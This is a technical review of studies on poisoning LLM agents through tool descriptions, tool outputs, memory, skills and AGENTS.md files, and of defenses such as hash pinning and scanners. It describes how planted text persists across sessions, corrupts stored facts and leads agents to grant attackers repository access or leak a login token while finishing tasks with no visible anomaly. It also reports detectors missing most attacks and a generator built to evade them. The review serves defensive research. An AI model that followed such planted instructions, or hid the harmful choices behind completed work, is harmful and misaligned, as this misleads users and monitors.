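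A comparison run without the planted text matters most when the attacker wants something the agent might do anyway. An agent that collects too much data after reading a poisoned output might have done so without reading it. An unusual action is easier to attribute to the attack. In Rashidi's 20 comparison runs, for example, the agent never used any of the addresses or other details that the attacks specified.

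Ordinary drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. In *Drift No More?* (2025), models' behavior moved away from reference behavior over many turns but stabilized, and reminders of the goal reduced the difference.

### Tests with text written in advance

Two 2026 studies avoid AgentLAB's main complication by using planted text that doesn't respond to the agent, and both include clean runs for comparison.

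In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow across 12 requests in a row. Comments in the code argued against the rule, and each new request added more. In one setting, the rule was to save time by skipping an extra security check. GPT-5 mini never broke this rule at first, but by the ninth request it did so in every run. The order of the requests varied between runs, so a few difficult requests near the end can't explain the rise.

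Of these studies, this one comes closest to demonstrating cumulative influence, but it has only ten runs per setting. An average over ten runs can also rise steadily without any single agent changing gradually, for example if one more agent abruptly abandons the rule at each request and never returns to it.

The other models mostly followed the rule in that setting. In another setting, violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increased even without the comments. A second check for only deliberate violations did not confirm this increase, so the agents may have failed to apply the rule rather than chosen to break it. GPT-5 mini drifted towards more security, which attackers seldom want. But the comments led Grok Code Fast 1 to stop anonymizing user records in some runs.

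Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, kept the planted text completely fixed. An outside organization sent the user a notice with a request, such as permission to publish a private thank-you message as a testimonial. In the attacked runs, the notice also contained hidden text that only the assistant could read. The assistant and a simulated user then had up to five exchanges about each of 25 requests. These are the results with GPT-5 playing the user, with the clean rate first and the attacked rate second:

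| Assistant | Recommended the request in its first reply | Supported it again after a user reply | Supported it right after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% → 92% | 28% → 44% | 21% → 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% → 100% | 24% → 92% | 25% → 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 44% | 16% → 36% | 17% → 25% |

The hidden text had its strongest effect immediately, which is the opposite of gradual drift. GPT-5 recommended the organization's request in 92% of its first replies but supported it in only 45% of all its replies. The number of requests GPT-5 repeatedly supported rose from 7 to 11, which could be chance, but Gemini's rose from 6 to 23, which is much too large an increase to be chance.

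The influence lasted partly because Gemini turned the user's objections into new arguments. When the user refused to allow the testimonial, Gemini pointed out that the organization could publish it without naming the user's employer, and asked the user to reconsider. The user refused again, and Gemini accepted the decision. The attacker supplied nothing new during this exchange. A fixed text can therefore have different effects over the course of a conversation, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that its influence grew.

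### Repeating the request and scanning the outputs

Jiang and colleagues tried two defenses against objective drifting. One repeated the user's request at every turn, and the other used a small language model trained to detect malicious instructions in tool outputs. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No defense | Request repeated | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0% | 5.3% |
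| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 69.0% | 25.3% |

Repeating the request lowered the attack's success rate on every model, but the attack still worked on Qwen-3 more than two-thirds of the time. The small drop on Gemini, from 15.8% to 10.3%, may not be real. Those rates would fit 3 successes in 19 cases and 3 in 29, in which case the defense may not have stopped any attacks.

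Repeating the user's request did little to stop task injection on some models. The attack success rate went from 21.5% to 20.8% on GPT-5.1 and from 93.1% to 95.1% on Qwen-3. This is probably because task injection adds a second task without replacing the user's goal, so a reminder of that goal doesn't conflict with what the attacker wants. The detector was far more effective, cutting the rate on Qwen-3 to 6.9%.

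The detector looks for malicious instructions, and it stopped about nine in ten of the objective-drifting attacks that otherwise succeeded on GPT-5.1. Most of those attacks therefore probably contained something close to an ordinary injected instruction, unless the detector was also removing harmless sales text. The attacks that worked on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more likely to have relied on subtle influence, because the detector didn't change their success rates, but there may have been only a few of them.

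## What survives the end of a session?

A new session starts with an empty history. Text that an agent read in an earlier session can reach the new one only if the agent or the host saved it to durable state, such as a memory file, and one of them reads it back into the context.

A poisoned tool description returns in each new session for as long as its server stays in the host's configuration, because the host fetches the descriptions again from every server listed there. Poisoned tool outputs and files don't return on their own, but they can come back through durable state. Three 2026 studies measure how often that happens and what the poisoned text does then. The researchers planted their text in requests, notes, documents and tool outputs, never in tool descriptions, so their success rates don't apply to descriptions.

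### Why storing the text isn't enough

Xie and colleagues divide a cross-session attack into four stages. In injection, the agent reads the planted text. In persistence, something derived from that text enters durable state, though not necessarily in the original wording. In incorporation, the agent reads that material back in a later session, and in activation, the material changes what the agent does.

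Their formula for the context at one step shows why storage alone can't influence an agent. In simplified form:

C = A(I, H, p, q)

The procedure A assembles the context C from the developer's instructions I, the history H of the present session, the current input q, and p, the part of durable state loaded at that step. The rest of durable state stays outside C, so a planted note can't affect the model until a session loads it, and even then the model may ignore it.

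The success rate of an attack is therefore a product of three rates:

success rate = share stored × share of those read back × share of those acted on

Xie and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark of 486 cases in shopping, travel and finance. In the first session, the agent received an adversarial request and could write to durable state. The researchers then ended the session, deleted its history and sent an ordinary request in a new one. On average, the agents stored the planted material in 77.4% of cases, read back 86.3% of what they had stored once in a later session, and acted on 64.6% of what they read back. The attacks' overall success rate was 41.9%, slightly below the product of those three figures because each is an average over models and tasks.

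Two models in the shopping tasks had similar success rates for quite different reasons:

| Model | Stored | Read back | Acted on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |

GLM-5.1 usually didn't store the planted material, but it acted on it whenever a later session read it back. Llama-3.1-8B stored planted material in its durable state in 96% of the attacks, but only 28% of the attacks changed the agent's behavior.

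Where material is stored also matters. Material in files that the host always loads reached the later context every time, while material that the agent had to search for reached it only about half the time. When it didn't, the agent had usually never run a search. A tool description that the host loads up front is like the always-loaded files in this respect.

### Stored attacks and direct attacks

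Li and colleagues compared attacks that wait for a later request with attacks that take effect at once. They wrote four versions of each of 474 scenarios, for a total of 1,896 cases. In the direct version, a poisoned tool output is meant to make the agent do harm during the same request. In the other three, the agent reads the poisoned output during one request and could do harm during the next, which is itself harmless. Between the two requests, the planted text stays in the session history, in the agent's memory or in its skills, which are written procedures that the agent reuses for particular kinds of tasks.

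The researchers tried three kinds of attack on seven models. A planted instruction directs the agent to do something when a later request provides the occasion. A variant has the agent first ask the user for details that the attacker lacks. A corrupted fact contains no order at all and only replaces a correct detail, such as a product's identification number, with a wrong one. These are the average success rates:

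| Attack | Direct | Session history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction that asks the user for details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Session history ends with the session, so it is not durable state. In the main test, both requests came in the same session, so the figures for memory and skills measure how well planted text carries over to the next request. A separate test, described later, covers new sessions.

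Planted instructions worked about 3.7 times as often when stored in memory, and 4.5 times as often when stored in skills, as when given directly. A model's resistance to an immediate command is therefore weak evidence that it will resist a stored one. Li and colleagues suggest that skills are effective because the agent treats them as guidance on how to work. But they used a different attack template for each type of state, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

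The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-5.4 obeyed 3.7% of direct instructions and none that stayed in the session history, but about 35% of those in memory or skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 92.6% of the instructions in its skills and 25.3% of those in its memory. Llama-3.3-70B obeyed none of the instructions in its skills but 25.3% of those in its memory. A developer can't tell which kind of state needs the most protection without testing the particular model.

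The attack that asks the user for details almost never worked directly, because the agent lacked information it needed. In one stored case, the user asked for nearby coffee shops. The agent asked for the identifier of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator, gave that person access, and then listed the coffee shops. A language model played the user in these tests and was meant to supply such details. A real user might well wonder why the agent asked about a repository, so the rates for this attack are probably too high.

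The same language model also simulated the tools' outputs. To check that the results didn't depend on this, Li and colleagues repeated the attacks in OpenCode, a working coding agent, with real file operations and database queries in an isolated workspace. They added the planted text to a web page that the agent retrieved. Over 150 tasks per model, the attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time on Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% on DeepSeek-V3.2.

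### Why corrupted facts did more harm

A planted instruction works only if the agent adopts a goal that the user never gave it. A corrupted fact can cause harm while the agent is carrying out the user's own request, because the agent looks up a detail it needs and the detail is wrong. In one simulated case, a shop owner asked the agent to remove a discontinued product that it had saved earlier. The agent used the right tool but deleted a different product, because the attacker had supplied the identification number.

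The rates for memory and skills show that the difference arises after storage. Dividing the success rate by the share of runs in which the agent wrote to durable state gives the share of stored items that led to harm:

| Planted text | Stored | Succeeded | Success among stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in memory | 84.1% | 32.4% | 39% |
| Corrupted fact in memory | 70.3% | 40.7% | 58% |
| Instruction in skills | 81.3% | 39.2% | 48% |
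| Corrupted fact in skills | 65.6% | 58.8% | 90% |

The agents stored corrupted facts less often than instructions, but were much more likely to act on the ones they had stored.

Xie and colleagues found the same order in their tests. Attacks meant to change a fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attacks on the agent's actions and 6.8% for attacks on its preferences. They argue that an agent can accept a new fact as background knowledge, but a planted preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses to choose. Agents read the planted material but didn't act on it in some cases, and in just over half of those, this was because they kept their existing criteria.

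Preferences are sometimes easier to change, however. AgentLAB's memory-poisoning attacks, which also planted false preferences, worked in at least a third of cases on every model. The tasks and attack texts were different, and an agent may be more likely to follow a planted preference when the user's request leaves the choice open.

Corrupted facts are also hard for defenders to detect. They contain no instruction for a detector to find, and a check on whether the agent chose a suitable tool will pass the call. To catch one, somebody has to compare the stored fact with a trustworthy source.

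### Twenty requests later, and in a new session

Li and colleagues then inserted harmless requests between the poisoned output and the request it could affect, up to a total of 20 requests. They did this only for corrupted facts. The attack's success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the corrupted facts were in session history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when they were in skills.

A likely reason is that later material in the session history makes an early fact harder to find, while the agent reads a skill afresh when a task calls for it. Even in session history, the attack still worked two times in five after 20 requests, far above the near-zero rates that Zhou and colleagues found for plain poisoned descriptions late in a 20-step task. The results differ because an agent that needs a product number will look for one, while an instruction with a trigger condition works only if the agent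 recalls it unprompted. Planted instructions in skills have not yet been tested over this many requests.

The researchers tested new sessions on two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-Flash. They took the cases in which the agent had stored the planted text but the attack had failed, and sent another harmless request in a fresh session, with no new injection. The table gives the share of stored attacks that had succeeded before and after this extra attempt:

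| Planted text | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in memory | 41.0% → 85.6% | 8.5% → 18.3% |
| Instruction in skills | 27.2% → 28.6% | 7.1% → 8.9% |
| Corrupted fact in memory | 60.7% → 94.3% | 27.6% → 57.1% |
| Corrupted fact in skills | 91.7% → 93.6% | 100% → 100% |

These totals can't fall, since they count every attack that succeeded on either attempt. But the rise for instructions in the memory of Qwen3.5-Plus is larger than a simple second chance would explain. Of the attacks that had failed at first, the share that succeeded in the new session was:

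(85.6 − 41.0) ÷ (100 − 41.0) ≈ 76%

The first attempt had worked only 41.0% of the time, and the second was made only on cases where the first had failed. One possible explanation is that an agent with no history relies more on its memory, although the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. By contrast, instructions in skills that failed once nearly always failed again. A failed attack can still leave an instruction in memory that works later, and starting a new session doesn't remove it.

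### Harm behind a finished task

Users have little reason to suspect an attack when the agent has done what they asked. In the main test by Li and colleagues, six of the seven models completed all of the user's requests in more than 60% of the attacked runs. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the attack succeeds and the agent also completes the task.

In one example, an expense record lists Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse. An imported note contains an instruction to name a different company, Harbor Clearing, in future summaries, and the agent saves this as a standing rule. The note then disappears, but when the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent writes a complete one that lists Harbor Clearing as the company to reimburse.

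The benchmark has 288 such cases. The researchers ran each case three times on every combination of two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, and two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the planted rule came from outside content and the agent stored it, the agent followed it in a later session 59.4% to 76.4% of the time, depending on the combination. The program made more difference than the model. With either model, the rate was 12 to 17 percentage points lower in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, while changing the model moved it by about three points at most.

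In 55.7% of these cases, averaged over the four combinations, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and showed no anomaly. The figure was 83.4% when the target was a project's code, data or settings. Some of the resulting plans included steps for validation and approval, with the unauthorized setting among the things to approve.

The 55.7% covers only cases in which the agent had stored the rule, so the rate for all attempts is lower. The test also made storage easier than it might be in practice. The user's task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and if the agent didn't store the rule, the researchers could prompt it once more.

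"No anomaly" also has a narrow meaning here, which is that the agent didn't loop, contradict itself or repeat actions without progress. The wrong choice doesn't count as an anomaly, so these attacks may still be visible. Anyone who compared the expense summary with the original record would see the wrong company, but a monitor that looks for erratic behavior wouldn't flag it.

In a smaller test with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues ran unrelated sessions between planting a rule and giving the agent the task. After four such sessions, the success rate for rules the agent had stored at the start fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini. With each model, nine attacks that had worked with no sessions in between failed after four, while three that had initially failed now worked, so chance probably plays some part.

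Claude Code also kept state other than memory between sessions, so the main results can't be attributed to memory alone. A further test carried over only the agent's memory. An image on a web page contained a planted instruction to favor a certain product in future rankings. Claude Code running Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 40.0% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. In six cases, the agent favored the product even though the researchers' check had found no complete rule in its memory, so finding nothing in a memory file doesn't prove that it is clean.

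### A tool server registered for later sessions

An agent's configuration also persists between sessions, and it can determine which tool servers start in each one. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a planted file that targeted this configuration. The firm's software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a package known to be malicious. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file, a plain text file in which developers leave instructions for coding agents. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes and was in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session.

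No malicious code ran on the customer's machine. The effect on later sessions comes from a test in which the firm's researchers gave the same file to OpenAI's Codex inside an isolated virtual machine. Codex added a tool server to its settings. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) identifies it as an MCP server. Because the settings apply to the whole computer, every later Codex session runs the attacker's command, whichever project the user opens, as Markovic explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

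The planted text had to influence the model only once. After that, Codex starts the server as part of its normal operation, even if the model would refuse the same text in a later session. The malicious part was the command behind the server entry. A poisoned file led to the creation of the malicious server, and no tool description was involved, so this case doesn't show a poisoned description surviving the end of a session.

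Forever Security reports that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. They also wrote a similar file for Claude Code. About half the time, it got the agent to send its traffic, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, and the researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex.

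The firm sells monitoring for AI agents, and these are its own figures. Nobody knows how the file got into the customer's folder. The researchers demonstrated that a web page can save such a file there without a click, but Byte Sized Security's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) points out that the customer's file may have arrived another way. Forever Security doesn't expect a fix from OpenAI or Anthropic, because an agent that follows an instruction file in its folder is working as its developers intended.

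### Checking what the agent stores

Li and colleagues tried three defenses on four models, with 450 cases per model:

| Defense | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Reliability instructions in the agent's prompt | 21.4% |
| A detector that marks unsafe tool outputs as untrusted | 19.8% |
| A detector that checks tool outputs and blocks unsafe writes to memory and skills | 16.4% |

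The best defense roughly halved the success rate, but between 11.3% and 22.2% of attacks still worked, depending on the model. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from checking writes, because the last two defenses used different detectors and the better result may partly reflect a better detector. On Qwen3.5-Flash, the defense that checked only tool outputs did slightly better, with 9.8% of attacks succeeding compared with 11.3%.

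Checking writes makes sense in principle because the write is the last chance to stop planted text before it outlives the session. The text is hard to detect both when it arrives and when it comes back from storage. Xie and colleagues tried four publicly available detectors on their own attacks. When the planted text first arrived, the detectors caught between 0% and 14.8%. When the stored material came back in the later session, three of them caught 15.3% or less and the best caught 36.2%.

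Li and colleagues tested a write check that covers only memory and skills. Codex registered the malicious server by changing a configuration file, so a defense for coding agents would also have to cover configuration files.

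## Does pinning or scanning tool descriptions help?

Pinning stops a provider from changing a tool's description unnoticed after approval, and scanning catches some descriptions that were malicious from the start. Both keep text out of the context, so it doesn't matter how long that text would have influenced the agent. But pinning doesn't protect against poisoned tool outputs, and a simple scanner rejected fewer than half of the attacks in one test.

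### How pinning works

Pinning takes three steps:

1. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a fingerprint of its name, description and parameters, and stores it.
2. Whenever the client fetches the tool list, it computes the fingerprints again.
3. If a fingerprint matches the stored one, the client passes the definition on to the model. If it doesn't match, or the tool is new, the client blocks the tool or asks the user to review it.

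The fingerprint is a hash, a value that a fixed procedure computes from the text. For a toy version, count A as 1, B as 2 and so on up to Z as 26, then add up the letters. Suppose the user approves a weather tool with the description "Get current weather in Celsius". The totals for the five words are:

32 + 99 + 80 + 23 + 88 = 322

The provider later changes "Celsius" to "Fahrenheit":

32 + 99 + 80 + 23 + 94 = 328

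The new total doesn't match the stored 322, so the client holds the tool back. This toy version is easy to get around, because rearranging the letters leaves the total unchanged. Real pinning tools use functions such as SHA-256, which turns any text into 64 hexadecimal digits and is designed to make finding a second text with the same result infeasible.

The fingerprint should also cover a tool's annotations, the provider's labels for how the tool behaves. In the July 2026 tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, instructions planted in annotations succeeded in 50 of 206 runs, or 24.3%, close to the rate for descriptions. Annotations can also affect the client directly, since it may skip the confirmation box for a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A provider could later add that mark without changing a fingerprint that covers only the description.

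The client has to compare fingerprints before the model sees the new text. This needn't slow the agent much, since the frameworks in the July tests fetched the tool list at most once per session. The caching rules in the July 2026 revision of MCP don't let unchecked text through, because a client that reuses a stored list is reusing text it has already checked.

Under that revision, Model Context Protocol clients also send the tool's name in a separate header, so a gateway (a program that controls traffic between clients and servers) can authorize a call without reading the rest of the message. This check can't replace a comparison of the full definition, because a rug pull can leave the name unchanged.

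### What pinning misses

Pinning would have caught Invariant Labs' trivia server, which changed its description after the user had approved it. It would have missed the company's first example, the adding tool, because that description was poisoned from the start and the client would have stored its fingerprint as the approved version. Pinning therefore depends on the quality of the first review, when the user has to see the whole description.

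Tool outputs have no approved version to compare with, because a weather forecast or a web page is supposed to change. A provider can also change a tool's code without changing its description, as the developer of postmark-mcp did. An organization that installs such a package can pin its version and review the code before each update, but it usually can't inspect the code of a server someone else runs.

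Blocking a changed tool also doesn't remove the server's earlier outputs from the session's history, or delete anything the agent saved from them to durable state.

### Honest updates

A user can't tell from a changed fingerprint whether the change is harmful. The switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit would trigger the same alert as a planted instruction. Trail of Bits, which makes a pinning tool, warns in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) that providers of large services may revise their tool definitions often. Users who receive too many alerts may miss a malicious change or turn the protection off. Trail of Bits recommends that organizations with frequent updates have security engineers review changes centrally.

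Suppose a user has 40 tools and each provider revises its description every two months. The user gets 20 review requests a month. If one revision in a thousand is malicious, the user will see one every 50 months on average, and has to stay attentive through about four years of honest updates to catch it.

Model Context Protocol reports that people who build autonomous agents tend to treat confirmation requests as friction, even without pinning, and rely on sandboxing, which restricts what a program can access. Most clients trust a server once it is installed. An agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. The client must then either block the changed tool, and perhaps fail the task, or let the new description through.

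### Software that pins and scans

Invariant Labs released a scanner ten days after its first disclosure. *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes how the scanner finds the MCP servers in a user's configuration files, connects to them and retrieves their tool descriptions. It checks these for hidden instructions, partly on the user's machine and partly through Invariant's online service. It also pins tools by hash and checks whether one server's descriptions refer to another server's tools, which can be a sign of shadowing. Users have to share their tools' names and descriptions with Invariant, but not the contents of their tool calls.

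Agent Scan, the successor to MCP-Scan from the security company Snyk, also covers skills, and security teams can have it scan a company's machines at regular intervals. The scanner has to start a local server to read its descriptions, and starting the server can be dangerous. The fake cryptocurrency servers found in November 2026 ran their malware on startup, so a scan could have triggered it. By default, Agent Scan shows the user each command and asks for permission before running it, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in a sandbox.

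A description can also change between periodic scans. And because the scanner connects to the server separately from the agent, a malicious server could send the scanner a harmless description and the agent a poisoned one.

Trail of Bits avoids both problems by placing its program, mcp-context-protector, between the client and the server, so the agent receives only what the program passes on. When the user adds a server, the program blocks all its tools and withholds their descriptions until the user has reviewed the descriptions, the parameter notes, and any general instructions from the server. If one tool changes later, the program blocks only that tool, but if the general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

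The review screen makes certain control characters visible, because an attacker can use them to hide text from anyone reading in a terminal. The program can also pass tool outputs to a detector the user chooses and hold back suspicious ones until the user releases them. Scanning these outputs partly covers what pinning misses, but Trail of Bits reports no detection rates, and the four detectors Xie and colleagues tried missed most of the planted text.

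Because mcp-context-protector has access only to the traffic to and from its server, it can't check whether a tool call fits the user's request. A developer who wants that check has to build it into the host, which has the full conversation.

### Signed definitions

A provider can cryptographically sign a tool definition so that the client can check who issued the text and whether anyone has altered it. The proposed Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) would add such signatures to MCP, using the login standard OAuth. According to Trail of Bits, ETDI could become a robust solution if developers adopted it widely, but it requires both tool providers and application developers to change how they work. They would also need a system for managing the signing keys. The Trail of Bits wrapper needs no changes by the provider.

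Signatures help against impostors and against anyone who tampers with a definition on its way to the client. They don't show that the text is safe, because a malicious provider can sign a poisoned description. A client still has to detect when a provider it trusts issues a new version. The signature also doesn't cover the tool's code unless the provider signs that too.

### How much scanning catches

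Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flags a tool description if it matches certain patterns typical of instructions, contains encoded text or is longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten MCP servers. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
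|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The pattern check caught every attack that the scanner detected, and the other two checks only added false alarms. Some of the 25 missed scenarios delivered their instructions outside the description, where the scanner didn't check, and the others used wording or characters that the checks didn't cover.

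At a false-alarm rate of 7.2%, a user who connected 40 harmless tools would get about three warnings:

40 × 0.072 ≈ 2.9

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to recommend it for a different kind of file. Good documentation often mentions other tools, and so do many attacks. A scanner could flag only references to tools on other servers, but it would then miss attacks that stay within one server.

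Shaikh and Montaruli counted a scenario as rejected whether or not any model would have obeyed it, so the 44.4% rejection rate doesn't measure how much harm the scanner would prevent. Of the scenarios the scanner missed, one had succeeded in 51.9% of runs and another had never succeeded. Measuring the protection would require running the agents again with the scanner in place.

The result may also be too favorable, because the scenarios were fixed. A real attacker could run a public scanner on a draft description and reword it until it passed. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MCP-ITP, an automated attack generator that reached an 84.2% success rate while evading detection. They conclude that scanning makes the most direct attacks harder but needs to be combined with pinning and output checks. They did not test pinning, and they leave change detection for future work.

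A small test at the company Workloft had much better results. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a scan that combines text checks with SHA-256 pinning. The scan caught all 20 poisoned tools the team had planted, detected a simulated rug pull, and raised no alarms on 42 real tools from the company's own servers.

The same team wrote the checks and chose the samples, so detecting 20 out of 20 is little evidence that the scanner would catch attacks from anyone else. The lack of false alarms on 42 harmless tools is also limited evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flags 7% of harmless tools would get the same result about once in 20 tries. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that a plainly worded attack could go undetected and that a tool poisoned before the first scan would become part of the trusted baseline. The unattended scan also can't reach five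 of the company's servers, because they require an interactive login.

MindGuard examines the model's attention for signs that a tool's description has affected a decision, instead of scanning the description for suspicious text. Its alarms were correct 94% to 99% of the time. But it needs access to the model's internals, which developers don't have when they use a model through a provider's API.

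### What the frameworks check

Shaikh and Montaruli also audited the code of the 12 configurations in their tests. In the 11 that use a framework, they found that the code that passes a tool's description to the model doesn't validate the text. No framework compared one tool list with the next, limited the length of descriptions or let developers keep a list of approved ones.

Agno, Smolagents and Pydantic AI have protections, but none of these detects instructions planted in a tool description. Agno can ask the user to confirm a tool call, but it doesn't check the description that prompted the call. Smolagents can run code in a sandbox, which limits the damage but doesn't keep poisoned text from the model. Pydantic AI checks that a tool's schema has the right structure, but a planted instruction is valid text and passes the check. Its ban on duplicate tool names blocked some attacks, but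 only incidentally.

### Who should check?

Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organizations, and all five were rejected. The maintainers of MCP's developer kit, who had received a report about rug pulls, replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls." They are right that a malicious server can choose not to announce a change. Pinning doesn't rely on an announcement, because the client compares the definitions itself. Reviewing tool calls is a poor substitute for pinning, because the stolen text can be out of view, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

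LangChain rejected two reports. Its developers replied to the first that their library is supposed to pass on information exactly as the MCP server provides it, and is the wrong place for validation. The second was about a function that skips the usual check of a tool call's inputs when the tool comes from MCP, and LangChain said the function was working as intended. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that LangChain leaves validation to the model providers, although LangChain doesn't say who should do it in either of the replies they quote.

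Microsoft's reply was about AutoGen, its own agent framework, which is separate from the AG2 framework in the tests. Microsoft argued that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. Similarly, deepset, which develops Haystack, expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service, but it agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

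This position is reasonable for a company that runs all of its own servers. It is much weaker against a rug pull, where the user may have vetted the server carefully before it changed, as in Microsoft's own invoice example. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for software that sits between agents and their tools, does include a check for changes to tool schemas.

In their response, Shaikh and Montaruli argue that each party holds another responsible, so nobody takes responsibility. That leaves the model's own resistance, which varies widely and could change with any update. No model provider guarantees it by contract. Shaikh and Montaruli want frameworks to scan tool descriptions, ask for approval of changes and compare successive tool lists. They say this needs neither another model nor much computing power.

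They also propose that MCP require a label distinguishing plain descriptions from instructions. If the server supplied this label, an attacker could mark an instruction as a plain description. The MCP project acknowledges that its annotations have the same limitation, since a server can call a tool read-only and then have it delete files. Any guarantee therefore has to come from controls outside the server, such as limits on network access.

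For each attack they consider in *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) assign responsibility to the earliest layer of the system that could prevent it and to another that could contain it if the first fails. They find that existing defenses concentrate on individual tools, with gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain. They base the assignments on what each layer can see and control, not on measurements of which defenses work best.

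The host seems the natural place for pinning because it can usually store approvals and ask the user about a change. A framework may not be able to do either, but it could compute the fingerprints and report any difference to the application built on it, so that each developer wouldn't have to write the same check.

### Official guidance

The Model Context Protocol requires clients to distrust tool annotations, but its other safety guidance for clients is mostly recommendations. Clients should show users which tools the model can access, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show a call's inputs before sending it, check outputs before the model reads them, and keep logs. The specification's page on tools has no rule on pinning or scanning descriptions, or on asking for approval again after a change.

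The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification went further on consent, requiring hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before calling any tool and recommending that users understand what a tool does before authorizing it. Even full compliance wouldn't stop shadowing, which needs no call to the malicious tool.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, included tool poisoning in its 2025 list for MCP as entry MCP03.

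The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued its own guidance in May 2026. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server the user already trusts can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval, and cites the WhatsApp demonstration as an example. The agency recommends that organizations:

- verify where tools come from, or check their authorization, before letting agents discover them automatically
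- sign MCP messages and give them expiry times
- treat every output as untrusted, even from a tool they have vetted
- keep an inventory of their agents and tools, with version numbers and known security problems.

The NSA doesn't specifically ask organizations to pin tool definitions. A version inventory would help with software that an organization installs itself, but it wouldn't reveal a new description from a remote server, because the provider can change the text without the customer installing anything.

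Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for businesses, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision leaves more of this work to the organizations that use MCP. Without protocol sessions, Kale says, security software has to inspect every request instead of relying on a check at the start of a session. For pinning, this means comparing each newly fetched tool list with the pinned definitions, because a client that checked definitions only when it first connected to a server could miss a later change.

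## What do context resets and separate contexts achieve?

Starting a new session removes a poisoned tool output, but a poisoned description comes back if its server is still connected. A reset therefore works only if somebody also removes the source of the text and any copies the agent has saved. Another approach is to keep suspect text out of the context where the agent makes decisions. Several such designs have cut attack success to a few percent or less in tests, though most trust tool descriptions and guard only against poisoned outputs.

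### What each action removes

The table shows whether each action removes four kinds of text from what the agent will read next:

| Action | Poisoned description | Poisoned output | Model's repetition of either | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing the history | No | The wording, but perhaps not the content | The wording, but perhaps not the content | No |
| Clearing old outputs | No | Yes, unless it is recent | No | No |
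| Starting a new session | No, if the server is still connected | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disconnecting the tool server | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deleting durable state | No | No | No | Yes, if the user finds it |

No single action removes all four. Disconnecting the server, deleting the stored copies and starting a new session do so together.

Compaction can remove a description that the agent found through tool search, but disconnecting the server may leave that description in the history until the session ends. Reopening a saved chat doesn't count as starting a new session. The host's configuration also persists across sessions, so deleting a server's entry from it disconnects that server from future sessions.

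### A recovery in order

Suppose an agent is preparing a spending report, a job of 30 steps. After step 22, the user learns that the description of a currency tool has contained hidden instructions all day. A careful recovery would go like this:

1. **Disconnect.** The user stops the agent, so that it can't save anything more, and removes the currency server from the host's configuration.
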